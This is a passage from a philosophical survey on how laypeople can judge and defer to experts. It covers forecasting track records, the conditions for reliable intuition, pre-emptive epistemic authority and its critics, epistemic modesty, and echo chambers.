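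Experts also judged their own past forecasts poorly. Many remembered giving a higher probability to what happened than they had. They often excused their own wrong forecasts as near misses, but few excused their rivals' wrong forecasts in the same way. A novice should therefore look for predictions written down before the event. Gardner and Tetlock suggest that both sides in a policy debate state in advance what they expect and what would make them admit they were wrong.

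Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that a later project sponsored by US intelligence suggested that it is possible to find talented political forecasters and develop their talent.

#### Regularity and feedback

A novice often has no record to look at, but can still ask whether anyone could have become good at the task. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to this question from opposite directions. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, and Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were impressively good. They expected to disagree. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, instead agree that people develop reliable intuitions only under two conditions:

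1. The environment is regular enough to contain signs of what is going to happen.
2. People have had plenty of practice at learning those signs, with quick and clear feedback on whether they were right.

Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, and researchers who studied how they did this found signs that were not yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information could show that a share was going to rise, its price would already have risen.

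Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between. His predictions came true because he was infecting people. Anyone who judged him only by his record would have thought he was an outstanding diagnostician.

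Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review in which James Shanteau sorted occupations by whether their experienced members performed well. Astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and livestock judges did, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did not. Doctors, nurses and auditors were on both lists because they were good at some tasks and poor at others. An auditor may be excellent at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting fraud. So a novice should ask about the task as well as the profession. A psychotherapist might be good at predicting how a patient will react to a remark, where feedback is immediate, but poor at predicting how the patient will be in five years.

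When the signs are weak, a formula often does better than a person. Kahneman and Klein report an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with mechanical ones. The mechanical judgements were clearly better in 63 studies and the experts' in eight, with no real difference in the other 65. Formulas use weak signs more consistently than people do. If a good formula exists for a question, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, a novice can ask whether the expert used it.

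These conditions apply to intuition. An epidemiologist who compares thousands of vaccinated and unvaccinated babies relies on the comparison rather than a trained hunch, so her conclusion can be reliable even if she has never studied the vaccine before. A novice judging her conclusion has to ask whether the method has worked elsewhere and whether other researchers have checked her analysis.

### Is expert opinion weak evidence?

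Some philosophers draw a much more general conclusion from research like Tetlock's. Mizrahi (2013), in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*, considers cases where the only reason to believe a claim is that an expert says it. He argues that inferring the claim from the expert's opinion is weak unless that opinion makes the claim significantly more likely to be true, and that research on experts shows it does not. He thinks experts are not much more reliable than a watch that is right 55 percent of the time, which few people would trust.

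Besides Tetlock's study, he cites findings that clinical psychologists get no better results from therapy than non-experts do, and that about one diagnosis in 12 is wrong enough to risk significant harm. The diagnosis figure does not support his conclusion, because a doctor chooses from a long list of possible illnesses, and someone guessing from that list would be wrong nearly every time.

One of several replies Seidel (2014) makes in *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water* is that people who do no better than chance are not really experts, even if others take them for experts. Mizrahi objects that this makes it impossible for any evidence to count against experts, a risk Seidel had already acknowledged. The reply also would not help a novice find out who the real experts are.

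Seidel's other replies are stronger. He points out that experts do more than make predictions. A historian may be bad at predicting wars but highly reliable about when past ones began. Hinton (2015) agrees with him on this point in *Mizrahi and Seidel*. Seidel also notes that nearly all of Mizrahi's evidence comes from politics, economics, medicine and psychology, so it may not apply to physics or chemistry.

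Mizrahi answers that some of his studies concern diagnoses and decisions, not predictions. He also says that if Seidel wants to treat some fields as special, he has to give a principled reason. That is a fair demand, but Kahneman and Klein had already largely met it. Their conditions explain why experience helps a livestock judge more than a stockbroker, and we can check whether a task meets them before we know how well its experts perform.

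In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi collects studies in which experts show the same biases as novices. For example, an arbitrary starting figure affected estate agents' valuations of houses as well as students'. These studies are a good reason not to think experts are free of bias. But a biased expert can still be much more accurate than a biased novice. A doctor's advice may depend partly on how someone words the options, but she still knows more about the disease than her patient does.

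Mizrahi's argument is also narrower than its title suggests. He excludes cases in which most experts agree or an expert is reporting common knowledge in the field. One of his examples is the 1989 announcement by the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. Anyone who believed them straight away was wrong, but the people who tried and failed to repeat the work were also experts. His argument gives a novice good reason to be wary of one expert's new claim or long-range forecast, but little reason to doubt what has been in textbooks for decades.

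When a novice relies on a single expert, she should not be more certain than the expert is. Botting makes this point against Mizrahi in *Two Types of Arguments from Position to Know* (2018). If a doctor says that a lump is probably harmless, the patient has no grounds for telling her family that it definitely is.

### Learning from how experts argue

Experts usually give reasons for their views. One way a novice can use those reasons is to see for herself that the premises are true and that they support the conclusion, which Goldman calls direct argumentative justification. This is often impossible when experts disagree, because many of the premises are esoteric, meaning that a novice can't check them, and each side will say that the other's evidence does not support its conclusion.

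In indirect argumentative justification, the novice infers which expert knows more from how they argue. Suppose one expert rebuts every piece of evidence the other presents, while the other never manages to answer hers. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but the best explanation may be that the first expert has more information or better methods. In that case, her conclusion is more likely to be true.

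The father who heard Marsh and Okafor argue about the stomach virus vaccine could use both methods. He can see for himself why Marsh's three cases prove very little. He can't judge whether Okafor's study properly accounted for the babies' ages. But if she explains how it did and Marsh just repeats that it ignored age, he has a reason to think she understands the matter better.

Goldman calls this kind of evidence non-conclusive, and it has some weaknesses. A novice may mistake a confident change of subject for a rebuttal. A dishonest speaker can make ten false claims in the time it takes to refute one, so his opponent seems to have left nine unanswered. Experts also ignore some criticisms because they have answered them many times. Written exchanges are fairer than live debates because both sides have time to reply and the novice can go back and check whether a reply addresses the point.

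### Why fluency and confidence mislead

Goldman allows that a novice can give a little weight to quick, smooth answers, since they may mean that an expert has already thought about her opponent's points. But skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that a speaker's manner is an especially poor guide in settings such as courts, where people pay well for a convincing manner.

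Confidence is unreliable even when it is sincere. According to Kahneman and Klein, people often feel sure because their information fits together well, not because it is good. An investor who has read the same rumour about a company in five newsletters may feel more certain than one who has read a single careful audit. People who are sure for this reason state their views too assertively, and others then believe them more than they should. Kahneman and Klein respond to the saying that true experts know when they don't know by adding that non-experts do not know when they don't know, so someone who expresses no doubts could be either well informed or unaware of what he is missing.

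Experiments suggest that people can discount a person's confidence if they learn how accurate that person has been. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge witnesses who had made a mistake. The mistake hurt a witness's credibility more if she had been confident about it than if she had been unsure, and the less confident witness could end up seeming more credible. This is sensible, because a witness who was unsure about what she got wrong may be worth believing when she is sure.

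People often don't find out how accurate an expert has been. In *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013), Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun found that confident but inaccurate advisers lost credibility when people learned their results. When that information was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying information about an adviser's performance if the adviser seemed confident.

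Some professionals deserve to be trusted when they say how sure they are. Gardner and Tetlock report that weather forecasters and professional bridge players are among the best calibrated groups that researchers have studied. They make explicit predictions and soon learn whether they were right. When a weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow, a novice can reasonably use that number. A political commentator who says he is 70 percent sure about an election ten years away has had no comparable practice.

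### When every argument sounds convincing

Sometimes a novice follows the arguments on both sides and finds all of them persuasive. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes this in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He used to read unorthodox theories of ancient history, such as Immanuel Velikovsky's, and they seemed obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals, and those seemed obviously right too, until he read the replies to them. He also found other unorthodox authors convincing, although their theories contradicted one another. He concluded that in this field, his finding a theory convincing was no evidence that it was true.

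The likelihood ratio used earlier to weigh a second expert's agreement can make his reasoning more exact. Suppose a reader is 5 percent confident in a theory because nearly every historian rejects it, and then reads a book that convinces her. If books defending false theories would convince her as often as books defending true ones, the ratio is 1 and she should still be 5 percent confident. If 90 percent of books defending true theories would convince her, and 60 percent of books defending false ones, the ratio is 1.5 and her confidence should rise only to about 7 percent. The ratio may be closer to 1 than she thinks, because unconvincing defenses of false theories rarely get published, so she seldom sees them.

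Alexander thinks that people who can't tell good arguments from bad ones in a field are right to ignore an argument they can't answer, even though this can look stubborn. Someone who changed her mind every time she lost a debate would end up believing whatever the best debaters wanted her to believe. He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and is wary of it mainly in fields where he knows little and where bad arguments are known to be persuasive.

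The rule works only if the reader's starting point is good. If she learned history from Velikovsky's followers, ignoring clever arguments would keep historians from correcting her mistakes. She should therefore start from what most historians think, not from whichever view she heard first. She can also check any claims that don't take expertise to check. If a book's case depends on its translation of an ancient inscription, and the museum that holds the inscription gives a completely different translation, she has good reason to doubt the author, however convincing she found the rest of the book.

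## Deciding how far to defer

Suppose a patient has found a doctor he has every reason to trust, and she tells him that his chest pain is almost certainly heartburn. He also knows that the pain comes on after meals, which fits her diagnosis, but that his father had a heart attack at 50. He could weigh this evidence together with her opinion, or set it aside and believe her. Philosophers call the second option pre-emption, because the expert's verdict replaces the novice's own reasons instead of being added to them.

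The idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who was writing about how people should respond to an authority's orders. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light because the law requires it, and she doesn't weigh her hurry against the law. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. Zagzebski thinks that if a person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing an authority than by working it out herself, the authority's belief should replace all her other reasons on the question. Raz's version was milder, since he excluded only reasons against doing what the authority ordered.

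### The argument from track records

Raz imagines someone who is wrong more often than an authority. This person makes up her own mind first, then gives the authority's view some extra weight whenever they disagree. When the extra weight leads her to adopt the authority's view, she is wrong only as often as the authority. When she still keeps her own view, she is wrong as often as before. She can therefore match the authority's record only by following it every time.

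Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75 percent of the time and red the rest. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75 percent of the time. People tend to choose green only 75 percent of the time, which makes them right on about 62.5 percent of flashes (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey objects that someone could always follow an authority without discarding their own reasons, by treating the authority's word as strong enough to outweigh those reasons. She also thinks some policies are better than always following an authority, such as following it unless you are certain it is wrong.

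Whether that exception helps depends on how often the novice is right when he feels certain. Suppose a patient overrules his doctor on 20 yes/no questions because he feels certain she is wrong. He does better than he would by deferring only if he is right about at least 11 of them. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel follows the philosopher Thomas Grundmann in replying that laypeople are often certain of things that are false, sometimes because they know so little about the field. A patient should probably trust his certainty that he stopped breathing the last time he took penicillin, but he should not trust his certainty that antibiotics cure colds.

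### The argument from rationality

Grundmann and Jan Constantin defend pre-emption differently in *Epistemic Authority*, treating an expert's belief as an undercutting defeater, which is information that makes a piece of evidence unusable without showing that the conclusion is false. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives the example of Fred, who sees some widgets that look red. A trustworthy colleague then tells him that they are under a red light. The widgets may still be red, but their looking red no longer gives Fred any reason to think so, however long he looks at them. Similarly, a patient who learns that a doctor has already assessed his evidence better than he could should stop relying on his own assessment.

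The argument has two premises:

1. If a novice takes evidence that the expert has already considered and adds it to the expert's verdict, her judgement will differ from the expert's.
2. If her judgement differs from the expert's for this reason, it is most likely irrational.

It follows that a novice who adds the evidence will most likely end up with an irrational judgement.

The first premise is easiest to see with degrees of confidence. Suppose a doctor is 90 percent sure that a lump is harmless, partly because it moves under the skin. Her patient then reads that harmless lumps are three times as likely to move as dangerous ones. He multiplies her odds of 9 to 1 by three, gets 27 to 1, and becomes 96 percent sure. But she had already taken the movement into account, so he has counted the same evidence twice. Lackey replies that a novice could give his own evidence some weight and still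 adopt the expert's view. Hexsel answers that this works for a plain yes or no but not for an exact level of confidence, because giving the evidence any weight will change that level a little.

Grundmann defends the second premise by pointing out that the expert has the novice's evidence and is better at assessing it. He adds that the premise holds only if the novice has no reason to believe any of the following:

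- that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks
- that the expert's verdict rests on reasons from outside the expert's field
- that the evidence allows more than one rational answer

Grundmann thinks these conditions usually hold when a layperson consults an expert. This is optimistic about the third condition, since two good doctors might look at the same scan and one be 85 percent sure of a diagnosis and the other 90 percent. But a patient who can't read the scan has no basis for choosing his own figure, so he still does best to accept one of theirs.

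It is harsh to call someone irrational for being 91 percent confident when her doctor is 90 percent confident. Worsnip describes a more modest case for pre-emption, based on a worry Huemer shares, that people overrate their own impressions. Ignoring those impressions altogether may be the best policy people can actually follow.

### A symptom the doctor doesn't know about

An expert's verdict "screens off" a piece of evidence if, once we know the verdict, the evidence tells us nothing more about whether the claim is true:

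P(claim, given the verdict and the evidence) = P(claim, given the verdict)

This is a reasonable assumption about evidence that the expert has properly taken into account, but not about evidence she never had. The patient with chest pain told his doctor that it comes on after meals, but forgot to say that it also comes on when he climbs stairs. She put the chance of heart disease at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose that among patients otherwise like him, pain on the stairs is six times as common in those with heart disease as in those with heartburn. His odds of heart disease are now 6 to 9, or a 40 percent chance. He would be making a serious mistake if he stayed 90 percent sure that he had heartburn because a doctor had said so.

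The patient is unlikely to know that the symptom is six times as common, so he should tell the doctor about it and let her revise her opinion. Her new opinion will screen off the stairs as well as the meals. If he can't reach her quickly, he should get help from another doctor rather than rely on the old reassurance. A novice who isn't sure whether an expert has considered something can most easily find out by asking.

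### A dose ten times too high

Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. She says the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority, because he trusts his belief that he shouldn't take so many pills more than his belief in the doctor. Lackey replies that this is just weighing the doctor's advice against his own evidence, which pre-emption was supposed to rule out. Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails. If the doctor's advice means the patient's own reasons no longer count, he can't use those reasons to reject the advice.

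Grundmann's own answer is that an expert pre-empts only a novice's reasons within the expert's field. The novice can still use logic, knowledge from other fields, and what she knows about other experts' opinions. For example, if 4,000 pills an hour were ever a normal prescription, the patient would probably have heard of it. Grundmann also imagines five friends splitting a €242 restaurant bill. One of them, who is good at mental arithmetic, says that each person owes €450. The others can reject this without redoing the sum, because one person's share can't be larger than the whole bill. A doctor also can't overrule a patient about whether the patient is in pain, because the patient has a better way of finding out.

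A more realistic mistake is for a doctor to write 250 milligrams instead of the intended 25. The patient can compare the prescription with the leaflet in the box, or ask the pharmacist. Either way, he learns what other experts think, so on Grundmann's view he can question the dose without claiming to know any pharmacology.

Even without a leaflet, a patient's strong feeling that the dose is too high can be evidence of a mistake. Grundmann gives such feelings no weight. He thinks a strong feeling of absurdity can't show that an expert has slipped up, just as widgets looking extremely red would not show that Fred's colleague was wrong about the light. But he assumes that the expert's verdict came from weighing the evidence, and a dose with a misplaced zero did not. Suppose that one prescription in 1,000 contains a tenfold slip, and that one patient in 10,000 really needs ten times the usual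 dose. The odds are then about 10 to 1 that a prescription for such a dose is a mistake. A patient with only a rough sense that doses like this are rare therefore has good reason to phone the doctor before taking the first pill.

Grundmann also replies that experts often say true things that sound absurd. His best example is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other two doors to show that the car isn't there, then lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Grundmann cites research in which about 85 percent of people did not switch, apparently because they thought the chances were equal. But switching wins two times in three, because the first choice is wrong two times in three and the car must then be behind the remaining door. Anyone who rejected expert claims because they sound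 absurd would get this wrong.

Worsnip thinks absurdity is a better reason to doubt one expert than to doubt a near-consensus. It is hard to imagine most genuine experts in a field agreeing on something absurd, and if they did, they might well be right. So a patient shocked by his doctor's advice should usually see a second doctor before rejecting it.

### Leaders who abuse their authority

Pre-emption is most dangerous when the authority is malicious. Lackey points out that someone raised among white supremacists may sincerely judge that she will do better by believing the group than by thinking for herself, because the group taught her how to judge. Lackey also imagines a pastor who tells a woman in his church that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces everything she knows about men and women, it seems she ought to believe him.

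Grundmann replies that the woman will usually know that most other moral authorities disagree with the pastor. But he admits that if her community had no contact with the outside world, it would be rational for her to accept what the pastor said. He defends this by saying that rational beliefs are sometimes false, which is true but not much help to her.

Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises a further problem for both the original and the revised versions of pre-emption. In one of her cases, as Hexsel reports it, an American gynaecologist used his medical authority to sexually assault thousands of patients over 30 years. If a patient objects and the doctor assures her that the procedure is standard, pre-emption seems to require her to believe him. Hexsel replies that the expert's belief, not his words, pre-empts a patient's reasons. If the doctor's behaviour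 has already given her reason to think he is lying, she hasn't learned what he believes, so she may use everything she knows.

This reply is right in principle, and it fits Hardwig's view that laypeople may doubt an expert's honesty even when they can't question his reasoning. But a patient may need to know what a normal examination involves before she can tell that something is wrong. That is medical knowledge, and on medical questions she is supposed to rely on the doctor's word instead of her own judgment. She is safer if she can ask another doctor or bring someone with her.

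A cult leader often prevents this by forbidding followers to talk to outsiders. The ban cuts them off from other authorities' opinions, which they must know for Grundmann's reply to work. The ban is therefore a good reason to stop deferring to the leader, even for a follower who can't fault anything he teaches. Lackey describes another problem for followers who break away. After ignoring every other source for years, they will have very little evidence to fall back on when they reject the one they trusted.

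### Experts as advisers

Lackey thinks people should treat experts as advisers. An adviser's opinion is evidence, possibly very strong evidence, which the novice weighs with everything else she knows. Lackey compares the novice to a juror, who hears experts from both sides and then reaches a verdict on all the evidence. Absurd or predatory advice is no special problem on this view, because the novice's other evidence can outweigh it.

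An adviser should also be able to explain her advice. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, whose colleague has looked at a patient's test results and told her only that the patient has pancreatic cancer. Matilda passes this on to the patient. She may know it is true, but Lackey thinks she isn't in a position to assert it as his doctor, because she can't answer his questions. On the authority model, "because I'm an authority" would be an acceptable answer to those questions.

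Lackey suggests that when experts disagree, a novice who can't tell which is more reliable can still tell who explains things better or listens more carefully. These are good qualities in an adviser but, like fluency, they are poor evidence of who is right. The jury example is also less helpful than it looks, because a juror who accepts everything a DNA expert says about whether two samples match may still have to decide whether the defendant had an innocent reason to be in the house.

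The adviser model is riskiest when the novice is bad at weighing advice. Lackey herself gives the example of someone who is poor at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is excellent at it. If he weighs her opinion against his own impressions, the bias that made him miss the sexist remark may also make him discount what she says, so he would do better to take her word.

Katherine Dormandy takes a position between the two. She agrees with Zagzebski that a novice's reasons against a real authority's view lose their force, but thinks the novice should keep relying on any reasons in its favour. Suppose a botanist on an Alpine hike says that some purple flowers are Bavarian gentians, and a hiker had already concluded this from a guidebook. If the botanist turns out to be a fraud, the hiker still has the guidebook as a reason for the belief. Dormandy compares this to polling. A poll of 100,000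 voters and a poll of 100 may both put support at 50 percent, but ten more interviews will barely affect the larger poll's estimate and could noticeably change the smaller one's.

She is right that the hiker's belief is more secure with two supports. She is less convincing when she says that an informed amateur with reasons of her own can be more confident than the authority's word alone would make her. If the botanist has already considered the shape of the petals, counting it again in her favour is as much a mistake as counting it against her. Someone who counts only the reasons that agree with experts will also tend to become overconfident. In the earlier example, the expert is right 80 percent of the time and the learner 60 percent. If the learner raised her confidence to 86 percent when they agreed but left it at 80 percent when they disagreed, she would be 83 percent confident on average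 in the expert's answers, which are right only 80 percent of the time.

A novice can get the security without the overconfidence by remembering her own reasons but not adding them to the expert's verdict. Pre-emption allows this because it doesn't require her to forget them, and it also leaves room for learning. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Christoph Jäger criticises Zagzebski's approach as "Hobbesian" and prefers a Socratic one, in which authorities help people to reassess their own reasons. Grundmann answers that a student can follow both approaches in turn, as Matheson's logic student Dana could. If a student regularly reasons her way to the conclusions the expert had already given her, she has become an expert and can start relying on her own reasoning.

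In *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, Grundmann (2026) extends his defence of pre-emption to ten common challenges and argues that laypeople can still rationally scrutinise experts who have pre-emptive authority.

### When an amateur disagrees with a whole field

Most of these arguments are about one expert, but an amateur who thinks a whole field is wrong has to explain how so many people who know more than she does could have missed what she sees. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has worked on biological risks, argues in his essay *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* that she should almost never trust her own view over theirs. He thinks people should form their beliefs from the opinions of those who are at least as well placed to judge, and give their own opinion no more weight than any one equally capable person's.

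Lewis starts with two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have discussed all the evidence about one of them. Adam is 80 percent sure that it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40 percent sure. An outsider who knew only this should settle on 60 percent. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because neither has any reason to think their own judgment is more likely to be right. The case gets stronger with more people. If their errors are independent and don't lean in one direction, the average of ten people's estimates will typically be off by about a third as much as one person's estimate, and the average of 100 by about a tenth. When the others are experts, the amateur's opinion is far less reliable than theirs.

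Lewis then considers the excuses people make for ignoring experts. A student on an introductory economics course might learn that a minimum wage must cost jobs, because firms will dismiss anyone whose work is worth less than the wage. But in a poll, 38 leading economists were fairly evenly divided on whether a minimum wage makes it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. They all know the introductory argument, so some of them must know something else that the student doesn't. If she says that economists are politically biased, Lewis replies, much as Huemer does, that she may be too. Even if she is less biased, they know a great deal that she doesn't. If she has evidence that the experts haven't seen, she can show it to them. If they aren't persuaded, it was probably weaker than she thought.

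The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for more confidence in one's own judgment. His book *Inadequate Equilibria* explains why an amateur should expect to beat some institutions but not others. Hardly anyone can beat the stock market, because investors make money by correcting mistaken prices, but nobody can make money in the same way by correcting a central bank. After reading economists who criticised the Bank of Japan, Yudkowsky concluded that it was creating too little money, at an enormous cost to the country. He sided with these economists partly because he could explain why the bank's officials might persist in a mistake, since they had little to gain personally from changing course. The bank adopted a much looser policy under new leadership in 2013.

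He treats the growth that followed as evidence that he was right, but the evidence is weak because Japan's economy had already grown in 2010 and 2012, and it hardly grew in 2014. Lewis would also say that a good explanation of why experts might go wrong doesn't show that an amateur will do better. Drug companies have an incentive to exaggerate how well their drugs work, for example, but they can still get good results more easily with a drug that works. Lewis compares the best contrarians to venture capitalists, who have a few big successes but lose most of their bets. These contrarians' ideas are worth investigating, but not necessarily believing.

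Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* defends relying on arguments in a different way. Arthur hears a surprising claim about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and judges it 90 percent likely. When Charles, a 14-year-old delinquent, makes an equally surprising claim, Arthur judges it 10 percent likely. This is sensible while he has nothing to go on except who they are. But if both then gave full technical arguments, and Arthur could follow them and found them equally good, Barry's fame should make little further difference. In symbols, this is pre-emption in reverse:

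P(claim, given the argument and the authority) = P(claim, given the argument)

Which kind of screening off applies depends on what the novice can assess. A student who has checked every step of a geometry proof doesn't need to know who wrote it, but someone who has read a persuasive article about climate data does, because she can't tell what the article left out. Yudkowsky accepts that the argument rarely replaces the authority completely, since a good authority is more likely to know about evidence on the other side. Worsnip adds that some people are too unskilled in a field for their own assessment to be useful, and that they aren't irrationally ignoring evidence if they decline to judge it.

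Sometimes outsiders have evidence that a field needs. Hicks (2023), in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy*, gives the example of ACT UP, a group of AIDS activists who mostly had no scientific training but learned enough to challenge public health officials successfully. Hicks thinks the officials were competent but did not respond to the activists' concerns, and so did not deserve their trust. Hicks is criticizing Grundmann's *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, which partly blames distrust of experts on the idea that people should use their own critical thinking without restriction. A defender of pre-emption could say that the activists had evidence the officials lacked, such as what it was like to live with the disease. Hicks replies that the theory then gives them no guidance. This is partly fair, because pre-emption would permit the activists to use what they knew but gives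 no guidance on how much weight to give it. Lewis's advice to take new evidence to the experts is more useful here, and close to what ACT UP did.

### From full deference to dissent

The arguments support a scale with several steps between believing an expert outright and rejecting a whole field. Each step away from deference needs a stronger justification than the one before.

| What the novice does | What would justify it |
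|---|---|
| Accepts the experts' answer and their level of confidence | Credible experts agree, and she has no relevant evidence that they lack |
| Accepts the answer for now, but checks it | A mistake would be costly, or the answer is so surprising that it could be a slip |
| Adjusts the answer, or asks the expert to | She knows something relevant that the expert did not take into account |
| Suspends judgement | Equally credible experts disagree, or she has reason to doubt the only expert she can reach |
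| Sides with a minority of experts | She has specific evidence of what led the majority astray, and that it did not affect the minority in the same way |
| Dissents from the whole field | She can follow the technical arguments, has put her case to experts, and can show that their replies fail to answer it |

The patient whose prescription has an extra zero is on the second step, and the one who forgot to mention the stairs is on the third. Yudkowsky was on the fifth when he sided with the Bank of Japan's critics. Very few people ever have good reason to be on the last step, and someone who thinks she is there on several unrelated subjects is almost certainly wrong about most of them.

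If everybody deferred all the time, nobody would discover the experts' mistakes. Lewis proposes that people keep track of two levels of confidence, one based on their own assessment of the evidence and one that also takes account of other people's views. They should act on the second but tell other people the first. Suppose Adam is at 80 percent, and Beatrice moves from 40 to 60 percent after hearing his view and reports only the 60. If Charlie, who is also at 40 percent, averages her figure with Adam's and his own, he will get 60 percent, when the average of their three separate judgements is about 53. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues publicly for his own views on monetary policy but says that if someone made him dictator, he should carry out the policy that most economists favour.

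## How judging experts goes wrong

A novice can follow all this advice only if she can check experts without being one. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that she can't do this in the disputes where people most need help. He agrees that Goldman's five sources of evidence are the right ones and that people already use them, but he thinks a novice lacks the expertise to use them well enough to settle a serious dispute.

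### Does it take an expert to judge an expert?

Suppose a layperson hears a climate scientist debate an industry lobbyist. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to come across better than a genuine expert, unless the expert also debates well. So she looks instead at how many scientists agree, and the lobbyist says they all copy one another. To answer him, she would have to know how much scientists can defer to one another before it becomes too much. Many biologists reasonably accept evolutionary theory partly on trust, and drop lines of research because colleagues have dropped them. The right amount of deference differs from field to field, and Levy thinks only someone who knows the field can say what it is.

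Track records are also hard for novices to judge. If a car stops properly after a mechanic replaces the brake pads, the driver knows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that she needed new ones. On larger questions, even experts dispute what happened. Levy cites estimates that the 2008 recession led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries, but also evidence that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. If researchers can't agree on how a past recession affected deaths, a novice can't check which of them predicted the effect correctly.

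The lobbyist's funding can also be hard to judge, because he can point out that climate scientists depend on grants. People often reply that any scientist who overturned the consensus would become famous. Levy answers that overturning it would take years of work and help from many laboratories, and that hostile colleagues could make both difficult. He thinks a novice who is genuinely unsure can't rule this out, though he doesn't believe climate science works this way.

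Levy compares a novice who judges experts to an epistemic trespasser, an expert who makes judgements outside their own field. Trespassers' judgements are unreliable even though they have expertise in something. A novice who decides which side of a technical dispute has the better record, or the more independent supporters, is also judging matters she has no training in. Levy thinks her verdict deserves no more confidence than a trespasser's.

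Levy argues that people use the checks to extend trust they already have. A *New York Times* reader and a Fox News viewer each come across a professor with an impressive title, and each reasonably believes the professor their trusted source chose. If one of them is misinformed about the climate, it is usually because she started with worse sources, not because she failed to check credentials. Levy would therefore improve the conditions in which people trust instead of trying to solve the novice/expert problem. For example, reliable news sources could reach more people, and genuine experts could be easier to notice than charlatans. His model is the trade associations and stock exchanges that helped strangers do business once societies grew too large for buyers to know every seller's reputation.

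Levy's argument is strongest for disputes that have lasted for years, especially if one side has paid to make the checks hard to use. He points out that when a check gives an easy answer, people have usually used it already and the dispute has ended. But simple checks can still help with new disputes, as they would have in the German debate about diesel fumes. His remedy also requires somebody to decide which sources are reliable. He admits that this could give governments or companies a power they would be tempted to abuse, and citizens would then need a way to judge whether they had abused it.

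### Fields where only the skilled can recognise skill

The problem is worse in some fields than in others. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field "obvious" if an ordinary adult can see whether its experts succeed. For example, anyone can tell whether an axe has hit its target. Most passengers don't understand aeronautical engineering, but they know that planes rarely crash. In a "subtle" field such as number theory, an outsider can't tell good work from nonsense.

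She may still be able to check a subtle field through an obvious one. Nuclear reactors work, and the engineers who build them rely on particle physics, so she has a reason to trust particle physicists too. Nguyen, in *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*, adds that she can withdraw trust in the same way if fields that depend on a theory start to fail. This partly answers Levy, because some of her trust depends on results she can see.

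A cognitive island is a subtle field with no such link to an obvious one. Nguyen thinks the most likely examples are morality and the arts. Michael Cholbi concluded that nobody can use moral experts, since only another expert could recognise them and an expert wouldn't need their advice. Nguyen replies that most people are somewhere between novice and expert. He imagines a man who knows he misjudges what is racially offensive, but whose friend Jed has good moral judgement on other matters. When Jed says the man's Halloween costume is insensitive, the man changes it, although he can't see the problem himself. A student can also tell that a teacher knows more than she does if he keeps giving arguments that she hadn't thought of but finds convincing.

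These methods work only if a person's own judgement is roughly sound. An angry racist who looks for wise advisers will pick angrier racists, and their agreement will make him surer of himself. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can happen without any laziness or dishonesty. Listening to everyone equally is not a good solution either. Nguyen cites computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which listening to everyone equally helped only if people's confidence matched how often they were right.

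### Communities that teach distrust

Another trap can arise in any subject, even one with good tests. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018), Nguyen distinguishes between not hearing other views and having learned to distrust anyone who holds them. Someone who gets all her news from like-minded friends is in an epistemic bubble, and she can escape it by reading more widely. Members of an echo chamber believe outsiders are dishonest or malicious, so they can read outsiders' arguments every day without changing their minds.

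Disagreement can even strengthen their beliefs. If a leader tells his followers that newspapers will call them a cult, and the newspapers do, his correct prediction gives them a reason to trust him more. In 2016 some Americans believed that a pizza restaurant was hiding a child-trafficking ring. One of them, Edgar Welch, went in with a rifle to investigate, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. Other believers decided that he was a paid actor, which they took as further evidence of the conspiracy.

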